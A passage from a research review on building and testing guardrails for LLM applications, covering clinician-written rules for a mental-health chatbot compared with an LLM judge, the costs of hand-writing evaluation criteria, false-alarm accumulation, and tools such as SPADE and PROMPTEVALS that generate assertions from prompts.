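The clinicians separately labelled 94 user messages, first a pilot batch of 19 and then 75 more. For each message, they marked the type of crisis, which of the four checks were relevant, and the severity.

| What they labelled | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of crisis (seven options) | 81 of 94 | 0.79 |
| Crisis-resources check relevant | 80 of 94 | 0.59 |
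| Referral check relevant | 76 of 94 | 0.50 |
| Medication check relevant | 93 of 94 | 0.88 |
| Non-reinforcement check relevant | 85 of 94 | 0.72 |
| Severity (five levels) | 59 of 94 | 0.51 |

They agreed most on medication, where the rule is most concrete, though this result is based on only five relevant messages. They agreed much less on severity and on when a reply needs crisis resources or a referral, and most verdicts depend on those judgements.

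The two clinicians, both trainees, gave matching labels for 41 messages. For 52 others, the researchers used the more experienced clinician's label as the reference, under a rule both clinicians had accepted beforehand. The clinicians discussed the last message in a meeting, and the researchers report it under both labels. More than half the reference set therefore reflects one trainee's view where the two disagreed. The more experienced clinician also settled four open questions about the rules in written answers. When the researchers rescored everything with the other clinician's labels, none of their comparisons changed direction.

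A dispute over a message about self-injury led to a new rule. The question was whether "self-harm" includes injuring oneself without wanting to die. One clinician decided in writing that conversations about this kind of injury need crisis resources, and that conversations about disordered eating do not unless there is also a crisis. The team added this rule to the first check.

### What the solver can prove

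Lyu and colleagues used Z3, a program that can prove that a logical statement holds for every possible set of values, to prove seven properties of the rules. One is that, as the clinician had specified, the crisis-resources check never fails a reply about disordered eating when the severity is below crisis.

A separate program went through all 393,216 possible combinations of facts and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome, that a reply passes only if no check fails, and that each check can fail. The total is the product of 2⁴ combinations of the four crisis signals, 4² of the two grades, 4 values for the context, 3 combinations of the two facts about crisis resources (since a reply that contains 988 must also contain a resource), and 2⁷ combinations of the other seven facts about the reply.

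These tests take seconds, so they are useful whenever someone edits a rule. They catch any edit that contradicts an earlier decision before it reaches patients. But the solver cannot check whether the model's facts are right. If the model mistakes a plan for suicide for a figure of speech, the verdict will be wrong even though the rules were applied correctly.

The method comes from *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), which used it to label training data. In that paper's test, the same Llama model gave a usable set of facts for 192 of 200 prompts. All eight failures were on harmful prompts about self-harm. A developer can drop those prompts from a training set, but a live chatbot has to respond to the person who wrote the message.

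### The rules against an LLM judge

To compare the rules with an LLM judge, the researchers gave the same Llama model the full text of the rules and asked it for verdicts directly. They used 294 conversations from *Between Help and Harm* (2026), for which Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sent messages from public mental-health datasets to five chatbots. The sample includes the 94 labelled messages and four groups of 50, one of them all benign.

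| | Rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed crises | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies with 988 or 911 flagged for lacking it | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Benign conversations blocked | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Outcomes that varied between runs with random sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Time per reply | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The rules and the judge reached the same outcome in only 104 of the 294 conversations. The first two rows use the clinicians' labels as the reference. On that evidence, the judge is the better guardrail for a clinic that wants fewer interruptions. The rules interrupted more often without catching more crises, although 13 crises are too few to compare misses. The rules are also slow, taking about as long as CareGuardAI.

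The rules cannot make the judge's mistake of demanding a number that is already there, because they use code to search for it. The judge did not receive the result of that search, but a developer could correct the mistake by discarding the judge's complaint whenever the number is present. Most of the disagreement between the two methods would remain. When the researchers made this correction and also combined the judge's answers to the four checks by their own fixed procedure, the methods still agreed on only 41.5% of conversations.

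The judge was unreliable on the non-reinforcement check too. It marked 106 replies as failing. The first author reviewed 20 of these and found that 19 contained neither a numeric target nor any affirmation of the behaviour. The other was a real violation that the rules had missed. Letting the judge explain its reasoning cut the 106 failures to 35, so some of its errors came from how the researchers prompted it.

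The rules blocked some replies for leaving out an emergency number. Two of the five chatbots, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, never included 988 or 911, and the rules blocked 49 of GPT-4o-mini's 58 replies. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had sent each chatbot the message with no instructions. A clinic that used the rules would presumably tell its chatbot to give the number, and far fewer replies would then fail.

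### The price of assuming the worst

Failing closed, the policy of treating unknown facts as dangerous, began as a programming default, not as a rule the clinicians wrote. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether it catches crises that another policy would miss.

In a revision, the team added the self-injury rule, narrowed the definition of an acute spike in distress, and reworded the questions to the model. The number of messages with a crisis signal then fell from 55 to 30 among the 76 labelled messages for which the clinicians had not marked the crisis check as relevant. But the number detected among the 18 relevant messages also fell, from 17 to 15.

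The researchers then ran both versions on 500 health prompts that look dangerous but are acceptable, taken from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The number of blocked replies rose from 30 (6.0%) to 80 (16.0%).

The system stores its facts, so the team could find out why the new version blocked 50 more replies. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed one outcome out of 500. Applying the old rules to the new facts blocked 74 replies, so the new rules accounted for only 6 of the extra blocks and the reworded questions for the other 44. In 56 conversations, the model now answered that it could not tell whether the person was in acute distress. The guardrail treated these as crises and blocked all 56 replies. The team could not have traced the cause this way with a judge that returns only a verdict. However, the solver did not detect the problem beforehand, because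 it checks logic and not the wording of questions.

The guardrail added a referral to another 364 replies, 359 of them because the grade for distress or daily life was unknown. Only 56 of the 500 replies went through unchanged, so the researchers say the guardrail is not ready for users. They also have no tested wording for the messages that replace blocked replies.

The researchers worked out what two other policies would have done with the same facts. Treating unknown facts as absent would have blocked 24 replies, added a referral to 5 and left 471 unchanged. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a person would have meant 431 reviews. The researchers showed the clinicians these results in August 2026, and both clinicians chose to keep the cautious default.

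The policy would probably cause fewer problems in a mental-health service than on the 500 prompts. Those prompts cover health in general, and someone who asks about a drug or a diet has no reason to say how well they are coping. The model's instructions also don't specify whether a fact the user doesn't mention should be treated as "none" or "unknown", which might be easy to fix. Treating unknown facts as absent would have changed only two outcomes in the 294 mental-health conversations.

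If unknown facts hardly matter in those conversations, they cannot explain why the rules blocked 22 of 50 benign ones. The cause must then be facts the model got wrong or the rules themselves, so a different policy for unknown facts would not help.

### Clinicians as labellers

In most other projects, clinicians define the risks and label examples, and a model makes the decision. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter from the health technology company Verily. *npj Digital Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2026. The filter, a GPT-type model with detailed instructions, sorts users' messages into eight kinds of crisis, including psychosis, abuse and eating disorders. Clinicians' labels were used to test the filter, not to train it.

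On 1,800 artificial messages, the filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and raised 7 false alarms. The test was easy because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, and the other 900 messages concerned matters such as appointments and insurance. The two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed with a kappa of 0.99, compared with 0.59 for the crisis check in the rules project.

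A harder test used 794 messages written by people, half of them crises.

| Filter | Crises missed (of 397) | False alarms (of 397) |
|---|---|---|
| Verily | 7 | 56 |
| NVIDIA's content-safety model | 37 | 45 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 47 | 40 |

Verily's filter missed far fewer crises but raised slightly more false alarms. At these rates, if 20 of every 1,000 messages were crises, the filter would catch nearly all of them and raise about 138 false alarms. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend using it for screening, with a person reviewing the messages it flags.

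In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained small guard models for the health company Sword Health. Psychologists helped define three categories: safe, risk of self-harm, and risk of harm to others. A message about "drowning in work" counts as safe, as does one about past trauma with no sign of current risk. The language model GLM-4.6 labelled the 5,812 training messages, which came from simulated conversations.

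To build the test set, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages, marking about 42 as risky. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the risky messages, the larger MindGuard model wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones (about 34). The 8B version of Llama Guard 3, given the same three categories, wrongly flagged 6.6% (about 72). Most of the benefit may therefore come from the psychologists' definitions, which any clinic could give to a general guard model, and a smaller part from MindGuard's special training.

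These false positive rates are not comparable with the rules' 39 in 81, because nearly all the messages in MindGuard's test were safe, while the sample for the rules deliberately included many crises and borderline cases.

MindGuard has two practical advantages over the rules. It evaluates each message in the context of the whole conversation, whereas the rules apply to only one message and one reply, and risk often emerges over several turns. A clinic can also adjust MindGuard's threshold. However, MindGuard doesn't give reasons for its verdicts, and if a clinician thinks it treats self-injury wrongly, someone has to produce new examples and retrain it. Editing a written rule is much quicker, although the revision of the sixteen questions showed that even a small change of wording needs a full test.

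Verily's filter and MindGuard also check only what the user writes. Neither would flag a chatbot's reply that recommended a dose of sertraline in response to a sad but safe message.

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, use a classifier like MindGuard to guide the chatbot before it replies. When the classifier flags a message, a larger model checks whether the risk is current and real. If it is, the chatbot receives instructions on what to ask, which crisis resources to offer and how to stay supportive. Five licensed psychologists assessed 662 conversations with simulated patients. The researchers estimate that the share of appropriate responses to risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.5-27B. The psychologists saw no clear loss of rapport.

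This system avoids the bluntness of replacing a reply with a fixed message, but it doesn't check the reply the chatbot then writes. A clinic could keep the classifier to judge whether the user is at risk, the task on which the rules raised most of their false alarms, and add fixed rules to confirm that the reply contains 988 and gives no dose. Neither team has tested this combination.

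## Why does writing checks by hand not scale to thousands of applications?

An expert can write a few criteria in a few hours, which most organisations could afford. It costs more to then label enough outputs to test the checks, deal with false alarms and keep everything up to date. A drug company like GSK can spread those costs over millions of reports, but a teacher who builds a tool for one course has too few uses to spread them over.

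### Nearly a thousand domains

Vir and colleagues cite the K-12 guard model and GSK's translation checks as examples of hand-written guardrails, and say in one sentence that this approach "does not scale easily across thousands of domains and applications". They give no costs, but their collection of prompts gives an idea of how many checks developers would need.

The collection has 2,087 prompt templates and 12,623 criteria, or about six per template. Education accounts for only 40 templates (1.9%). Horse-racing analysis has 29, more than programming. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to name each template's domain as specifically as possible, it gave 974 different domains. The 13 largest contain 29% of the templates, and the other 961 average about 1.5 templates each.

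This probably exaggerates the variety. GPT-4o labelled each template separately, so "workflow automation" and "task automation" count as two domains. The collection includes only prompts that developers chose to share, so it leaves out the private applications of hospitals and companies.

### Pricing the work

Someone has to find the criteria, encode each one as a test, label outputs to see whether the tests work, run the tests on every output, and maintain them. If an expert takes one hour to find and encode each criterion and works 1,800 hours a year, the whole collection of 12,623 criteria would take about seven person-years.

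One hour each is a reasonable guess for writing difficult criteria. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, has about 2,500 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours of human work, although some of those hours went into writing the questions.

Experts write checks much faster when the work is familiar and repetitive. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) for notes that an AI system drafts from recorded consultations. They spent 919 hours and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics with a median of five criteria, or about 3.5 minutes per criterion. At that speed, one person would need about five months to write the 12,623 criteria. However, the researchers used only 1,646 of the rubrics, which nearly doubles the time for each one used. Every rubric also had to include the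 same two criteria, so the clinicians did not have to come up with those each time.

The largest medical effort of this kind is HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how language models handle health conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or almost ten per conversation and 185 per physician. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). If each criterion took an hour to write, the full set would have taken 27 person-years.

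The survey calls the cost of expert writing "prohibitive". OpenAI could afford it, but it was paying for a test that many developers would use. A clinic could not turn most of these criteria directly into a guardrail, because the physicians wrote them for particular conversations.

Seven person-years spread over 2,087 applications comes to six hours each, or about $600 at the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assume for a clinician. That isn't prohibitive either, so if writing the checks were the only cost, the argument against doing it by hand would be weak.

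Labelling takes more time. To measure recall, a developer needs examples of bad outputs, which are rare in an application that mostly works. If 2% of outputs break the policy, someone has to read about 1,000 to find 20 bad ones. At five minutes each, this takes 83 hours, nearly 14 times as long as writing the six criteria. Labelling outputs for every application in the collection would take about 97 person-years.

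A developer can save time by writing artificial bad outputs or reading only suspicious ones, but the measured recall may then differ from the recall on real traffic. Where mistakes are serious, one reader may not be enough. GSK, for example, had two specialists review each translation. *ProfBench* (2025), which tests models on professional tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, notes that expert-labelled sets of this kind tend to be small because the work is slow and suitable professionals are hard to recruit.

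Checks written in code cost almost nothing to run on each output, but six separate LLM judges add six model calls to every reply.

### Sharing criteria between applications

Experts could save a lot of work by writing one set of criteria for each domain, depending on how narrow the domains have to be. Six criteria for each of the 974 domains would be 5,844 criteria, or 3.2 person-years at an hour each. This saves only about half the work, because so many domains contain a single template. Vir and colleagues also sorted their templates into about 50 broader categories, such as healthcare and customer support. Writing six criteria for each of those would take only two months.

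However, broad criteria are less useful for judging quality. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics at several levels of detail, using pairs of good and bad answers. Rubrics written for the specific question were best for identifying the good answer. With coarser rubrics, LLM judges often marked both answers as meeting the criteria, which produced many ties.

Prohibitions are probably easier to reuse across applications. "Never give a dose" makes sense for every chatbot that answers patients, whatever they ask. Similarly, Park and colleagues' one list of 28 education risks helped guard models across many school topics. But a check that an answer mentions the patient's kidney disease is useful only when the patient has kidney disease. The argument against writing checks by hand is therefore strongest for criteria about whether an answer is correct or complete.

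### Criteria change as people grade

The calculations so far assume that an expert knows the criteria before seeing any outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that this is often untrue. They watched nine practitioners who had experience building LLM applications write assertions for a pipeline that picks out well-known people and organisations from tweets.

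Each participant had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several candidate assertions for each. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the assertions that best match those marks.

Participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some added a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first rejected any output containing a name that was not a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most names to be proper nouns. One participant said of another rule, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

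People could also agree on the wording of a criterion and mean different things by it. All nine participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the pipeline to ignore Nike altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same function, which looked for the character "#". The function matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and more grading could not have fixed the mismatch, because all the candidate functions rested on the same assumption.

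The clinicians who wrote rules for the mental-health chatbot also added their rule on self-injury only after disagreeing about a particular message. The nine volunteers' criteria may still have been unusually vague, because they worked only briefly and on someone else's tweets, and a pharmacist might begin with firmer ones.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time, because the participants adjusted them in response to the model's outputs. Teachers do something similar when they revise a marking scheme after reading more students' work. If criteria do depend on the outputs, a developer who changes the prompt or model may have to review outputs again and reconsider the criteria. The study did not follow anyone after deployment, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

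### False alarms add up

False alarms accumulate in any set of checks, as they would with the 28 education risks. If each of k checks wrongly fails a share f of good outputs, and the mistakes are independent, a good output passes all of them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The share of good outputs that at least one check flags is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| False positive rate of each check | Good outputs flagged by 6 checks | Good outputs flagged by 50 checks |
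|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 22% |
| 2% | 11% | 64% |
| 5% | 26% | 92% |

The average number of criteria in Vir and colleagues' collection is six, but a developer who accepts everything a language model suggests could realistically end up with fifty. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) built *SPADE*, a system that generates assertions from the edits developers make to their prompts. They found that a few edits often led to more than 50 candidate assertions, many of them redundant, and they warn that the results of too many checks can overwhelm developers.

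Real checks do not make their mistakes independently. If six checks each wrongly fail 2% of good outputs, together they could flag anywhere from 2%, if they all fail the same outputs, to 12%, if their mistakes never overlap. Fifty such checks could flag anywhere from 2% to 100%. A developer can measure the combined rate by running the whole set on outputs that an expert has approved. If mistakes were independent, a combined rate of 5% would allow each of six checks to wrongly fail about 0.9% of good outputs, but each of fifty only 0.1%.

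A 2% error rate may also be optimistic. In one test of EvalGen, a pipeline wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products, and the researchers graded them all by hand. EvalGen's four assertions wrongly flagged 39% of the good descriptions, which would require an error rate of about 12% per check if the four were independent. SPADE's nine assertions also flagged 39% of the good descriptions, but caught only 49% of the bad ones, while EvalGen's four caught 73%. The researchers had raised the limit on false alarms to 40% because SPADE could not find a workable set at 10%. Newer models would probably write and judge these checks better, but a longer list would still not necessarily catch more bad descriptions.

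Asking the model to try again helps a small set of checks much more than a large one. If each check independently and wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, about 1 good output in 670 would fail three times in a row with six checks, compared with about a quarter with fifty. Retries would help even less if a check kept wrongly flagging the same phrase.

If retries fail, a person may have to review the output. Hospitals already face this problem because their prescribing software issues many alerts. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs*, a review, describes a system that issued 97,151 alerts about patients' kidney function, only 15% of which led to a change in the prescription. The alerts were still useful, since 67% of doses were appropriate with the system, compared with 54% without it. However, *Evolution of technology and disparities in antimicrobial stewardship*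 reports that clinicians overseeing antibiotic use spent two to three hours a day reviewing alerts and another one to two hours acting on them, which led to alert fatigue.

### What happened to XCON

Companies tried to write down expert knowledge as rules long before language models existed. In 1978, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began work on R1, a system later renamed XCON. It checked customers' orders for VAX computers, added missing parts and worked out where each component should go. The first version, in 1980, had about 750 rules.

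Polit, who worked at DEC, describes the company's takeover of the expert system XCON in *R1 And Beyond*. Most of the engineers in the maintenance group knew little about AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage the system themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. When DEC built a second one, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train others. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

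Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that XCON had reached about 3,500 rules after more than 50 person-years of work. That is about 33 hours for each added rule, although that time also covered other work, such as rewriting the underlying software to run faster. At this rate, writing the criteria in Vir and colleagues' collection would take about 230 person-years.

Bobrow and colleagues also report that nearly half of the new rules corrected or refined what the system already did, 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% extended the task to jobs such as laying out cables. So even if the first version had been perfect, DEC would have had to keep writing rules as its products changed.

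By 1987, DEC's XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, says that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC was already writing a successor in a new language meant to make maintenance easier.

XCON was nevertheless a success. It configured more than 97% of VAX-11 orders, and Bobrow and colleagues considered its high maintenance cost well worth paying. Hand-written rules can be a good investment when a large company depends on one system, but a school with a homework chatbot has no comparable savings to pay for a maintenance team.

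A guardrail should also be easier to maintain than XCON, because six checks with separate verdicts interact much less than thousands of rules that together build one configuration. But medicines, school rules and models all change, so the checks will need regular updates too. If half of the 12,623 criteria changed each year and each change took an hour, maintenance would take 3.5 person-years annually. After two years, it would have taken as much work as writing the criteria.

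### What cheap code changes

A current language model can, in seconds and at almost no cost, write a function that counts sentences or searches for a phone number, so teachers and clinicians who cannot program can make their own checks. This helps with the programming, but Vir and colleagues think most of the difficulty is in working out the criteria.

Models can also help write the checks. Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each of 823 consultations, at about 2 cents per rubric compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. They then used the rubrics to rank notes from seven versions of the AI system. For the first four versions, o3's rankings agreed with a clinician's less well than two clinicians' rankings agreed with each other, but for the last three they agreed at least as well.

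This is partly because the later notes were mostly good, which made them harder to rank and lowered the agreement between clinicians. Two rubrics can also produce the same ranking while using different criteria. And a guardrail has to accept or reject each note on its own, which a test of rankings does not measure. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes the system, still want clinicians to define what counts as correct.

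In other projects, experts spent a lot of time reviewing what models had drafted. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, models drafted both the criteria and the scoring code, but developing the final versions still took about 150 hours of human work, including two rounds of review by six experts. The researchers found more faults when they tried the rubrics on sample solutions to 30 tasks. In medicine, *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that model-written rubrics were too uniform and sometimes missed the main points of a case, so clinicians selected and weighted the criteria. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) had three experts vote on every candidate criterion and kept only those with at least two votes.

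Those drafts came from models that are now out of date, and newer methods leave experts with less to correct. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates criteria for financial research, found that other generators named most of an expert's criteria but left out the values. For example, a criterion might require an answer to state a company's profit margin but not specify the correct figure, so an answer with the wrong figure would pass. FinAutoRubric supplied the expert's value more often than the other generators, and its scores tracked experts' scores at least as closely as the strongest competitor's did.

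The table shows what this progress does to each cost.

| Cost | What a current model can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding criteria | Draft a long list | Decide which ones suit the users |
| Encoding them | Write nearly all the code and judge prompts | Confirm that a test matches what they meant, as with "#Nike" |
| Labelling test cases | Label most outputs | Label enough of them to find out whether the model is right |
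| Running the checks | Judge each output | Handle the cases that software cannot resolve |
| Maintaining them | Rewrite a check on request | Decide what the new rule should be |

Making assertions easier to write could even make false alarms worse. When each one took an hour, a developer had a good reason to stop at six. Now that fifty take almost no effort, the developer has to decide which ones to leave out.

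## Can checks be generated from prompts and policy documents?

Language models can write usable checks from a developer's prompt or a policy document if someone has already written the requirement down. Generating checks from prompts is fast and cheap but misses any rule the developer didn't know about. Policy documents can supply such rules, and AWS sells software that translates them into logic. In a published test, this software approved very few wrong answers but also failed to approve most of the right ones.

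### What a developer's edits reveal

Developers often add a line to a prompt because they have just seen the model make a mistake. Shankar and colleagues designed SPADE to turn these edits into assertions. Their example is a streaming service that wants a note telling each user why to watch a particular film.

| Version | What the developer changes | Type of edit | Criterion it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
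| 1 | Asks for a personal note, given details of the user and the film | Inclusion | The note suits this user |
| 2 | Asks for links between the film and the user's interests | Inclusion | The note refers to those interests |
| 3 | Asks for a concise note | Quality | The note is concise |
| 4 | Sets a limit of 100 words | Count | The note has at most 100 words |
| 5 | Replaces the line about interests with a request for the genre and any actors the user has seen in other films | Inclusion | The note names the genre, and the actors are right |
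| 6 | Asks for awards or critical acclaim | Inclusion | The note mentions them |
| 7 | Bans any mention of race, ethnicity or other sensitive attributes | Exclusion | The note mentions none |

The types come from 19 pipelines built by users of LangChain, which makes tools for such applications. Each pipeline had 3 to 11 versions. About 35% of the edits were structural, such as a request for a particular data format, and 65% changed the content of the task.

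SPADE handles each edit in two steps. GPT-4 first lists criteria implied by the edit, then writes a Python function for each one, though it may write several for a vague criterion. A function can also ask a language model a yes-or-no question. For "concise", one function might count sentences, another might count words, and a third might ask a model whether the response is concise. SPADE looks at every version of the prompt because developers sometimes delete an instruction to save money and still expect the model to follow it.

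Some of the functions are too literal. The genre check looks for the genre's name in the note, so it would fail a good note that used "sci-fi" if the catalogue listed the genre as "science fiction". In another case, GPT-4 turned an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas into a search for phrases such as "unrelated". A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, but someone would still need to find the ones that remained.

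### Choosing a small set

When Shankar and colleagues kept every candidate assertion, the full set rejected every output, because a set rejects an output if any assertion in it does. SPADE therefore selects a subset, using outputs that the developer has marked as good or bad. Shankar and colleagues call the set's recall its coverage, and its false positive rate the false failure rate.

The selection is an integer program, a problem in which a solver has to find the best whole numbers within given limits. Here xⱼ is 1 if the solver keeps assertion j and 0 if it doesn't:

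minimise Σ xⱼ, subject to coverage ≥ α and false failure rate ≤ τ

In the experiments, α was 60% and τ was 25%. Suppose the streaming service has five bad notes and ten good ones, and three candidate assertions:

| Assertion | Bad notes it catches | Good notes it wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| Names the genre | 3 and 4 | Two |
| No sensitive attributes | None | None |

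The word limit alone catches three of the five bad notes, exactly 60%, so the solver keeps it and drops the other two checks. This is a poor result, since the check on sensitive attributes is probably the most important of the three. The solver drops it only because none of the fifteen notes happened to mention race.

To avoid this, Shankar and colleagues introduce subsumption. A set of assertions subsumes another assertion if every output that passes the set would also pass that assertion, so adding it catches no new failures. For example, a check that an output is a list with at least two items subsumes a check that it is a list. The word limit does not subsume the check on sensitive attributes, since a short note can mention race.

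The revised program minimises the number of assertions the solver keeps plus the number it drops that no kept assertion subsumes. Dropping the check on sensitive attributes no longer reduces the total, and in the experiments the solver kept such assertions. GPT-4 decides which assertions subsume which, and on average 82% of the relationships it reported were correct. An incorrect one may lead SPADE to discard a useful check.

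### Results on nine pipelines

Shankar and colleagues tested SPADE on nine pipelines, with about 75 labelled outputs each and 416 candidate assertions in total. The baseline kept every assertion whose individual false failure rate was within the limit. The percentages here are averages over the nine pipelines, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Assertions kept | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged |
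|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 235 | Over 99% | 32% |
| SPADE without subsumption | 18 | 75% | 12% |
| SPADE with subsumption | 168 | 93% | 10% |

The paper summarises this as 14% fewer assertions and 21% fewer false failures than the baseline, but both figures are differences in percentage points. In an average pipeline, SPADE kept 42% of the candidates, compared with 56% for the baseline, and wrongly flagged 10% of good outputs instead of 32%. That is about two thirds fewer false failures, so the paper's summary understates the improvement.

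The gain was largest on a pipeline that suggests outfits, which had the most false alarms. The baseline kept 67 assertions that were each within the limit on false alarms but together flagged 88% of the good outputs. SPADE kept 40 of them and flagged 22% of the good outputs, but it also missed 38% of the bad ones.

These results are optimistic because SPADE chose its assertions using the same outputs that the researchers tested them on. On new outputs, the assertions would probably catch fewer mistakes and raise more false alarms. The researchers also used ChatGPT to generate the inputs for six of the pipelines, so real users' inputs might cause other kinds of failure.

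Shankar and colleagues report that SPADE has generated assertions for over 2,000 pipelines, but they are counting runs of a public web app that produced candidate assertions without selecting among them. Most runs used a single version of a prompt, so SPADE had no edits to learn from. Users downloaded the assertions in 48 runs, although others could have copied the code from the screen. The best sign of practical use is the outfit pipeline, whose owner had put SPADE's assertions into production for tens of thousands of runs a day.

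### Criteria from a single prompt

Vir and colleagues work from one version of a prompt, which is all that many developers have. They produced the criteria in their PROMPTEVALS collection in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the prompt template and lists criteria of six types: format, choice from a list, length, content, style, and avoiding invented facts. The types come from an earlier study that interviewed 51 developers.
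2. GPT-4o rereads the template and adds any stated requirement it missed.
3. GPT-4o removes criteria that are incorrect, redundant, irrelevant or hard to test.

The extra steps reduced the number of corrections the lists needed. In a sample of 20 prompts, the researchers wanted to add an average of 1.35 criteria to each first-step list and remove 1.1. When they checked 200 finished lists, they added fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2.

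They then used the finished lists as reference answers to test how well other models generate criteria. Two criteria can mean the same thing in different words, so an embedding model turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the criteria are, up to a maximum of 1. For N reference criteria with vectors zᵢ and M generated criteria with vectors ẑⱼ:

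semantic recall = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(zᵢ, ẑⱼ)

semantic precision = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(zᵢ, ẑⱼ)

Recall compares each reference criterion with the most similar generated one, and precision does the reverse. Semantic F1 is their harmonic mean. Suppose the reference list contains "under 120 words" and "plain English", and a model generates only "the answer is brief". If the similarity of that criterion to the two reference criteria is 0.8 and 0.4, recall is 0.6, precision is 0.8 and F1 is about 0.69. That is a fairly high score for a list that omits the plain English requirement and doesn't specify the word limit.

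| Generator | Semantic F1 | Criteria per prompt | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained on PROMPTEVALS | 0.82 | 5.5 | 3.6 s |
| Mistral 7B, trained on PROMPTEVALS | 0.82 | 6.3 | 2.6 s |
| GPT-4o, in one step | 0.68 | 7.6 | 8.7 s |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.41 | 14.5 | Not reported |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 0.36 | 28.2 | Not reported |

Vir and colleagues report that the small trained models beat GPT-4o by an average of 21% in relative terms, or 0.14 on the scale. Even a useless list scores well above zero. In one of the paper's examples, a list of generic criteria such as politeness and spelling scored 0.34, though the prompt asked for three numbered options for each sentence of a draft.

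The small models also had an advantage over GPT-4o, which had one attempt. They had trained on 1,252 prompts with lists from the same three-step process that produced the reference answers, so they could learn the usual length and wording of those lists. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can cheaply imitate three rounds of GPT-4o. This is useful for a developer who wants new criteria after every edit, but it doesn't show that they are the criteria the developer needs.

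GPT-4o wrote the reference criteria, and the researchers checked them, not the developers who wrote the prompts. Vir and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may not capture everything a developer intended, and that ideally they would work directly with the developer on each list.

### A rule the prompt leaves out

Suppose a clinic's prompt template requires its chatbot to answer patients in plain English, in under 120 words, using only the attached leaflet. A model could derive three good criteria from this. But a reply that tells a patient to take 100 mg of sertraline a day from tomorrow could meet all three, because the sertraline leaflet lists the usual doses. The template omits the clinic's rule against giving doses, perhaps because the developer didn't know about it.

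SPADE would derive the rule only if the developer saw such a reply, recognised the mistake and edited the prompt. Developers change their criteria as they grade outputs, but one with no medical training might approve this reply.

A model with some medical knowledge might suggest the rule anyway. The instructions in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) rely on such knowledge when they ask a model to read a conversation and cover "everything a physician would care about". But the PROMPTEVALS benchmark would penalise a correct guess, because a generated criterion that resembles nothing in the reference list lowers precision. The guess could also be wrong, since a similar template might belong to a hospital tool that has to print the dose.

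Comparisons with criteria written by people are therefore a better test of a generator. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method, which started from broad criteria that people had selected, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. In one example, the request could not be fully carried out. The human criteria required the answer to state this, but the model's criteria checked details such as which software libraries the answer used, so a misleading answer passed.

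*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a comparison on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, in which replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones improved judgment accuracy by 27% on average. The models favoured format and length and neglected unstated safety and feasibility constraints. Giving them more computation did not close the gap with human-written criteria.

In medicine, *RubricRAG* found that models captured some of the general intention behind human-written criteria but not the clinical detail. Showing a model similar examples brought its criteria closer to the human ones in wording, but not always in meaning. This is also a reason to be cautious about the PROMPTEVALS scores, which depend on similarity between sentences.

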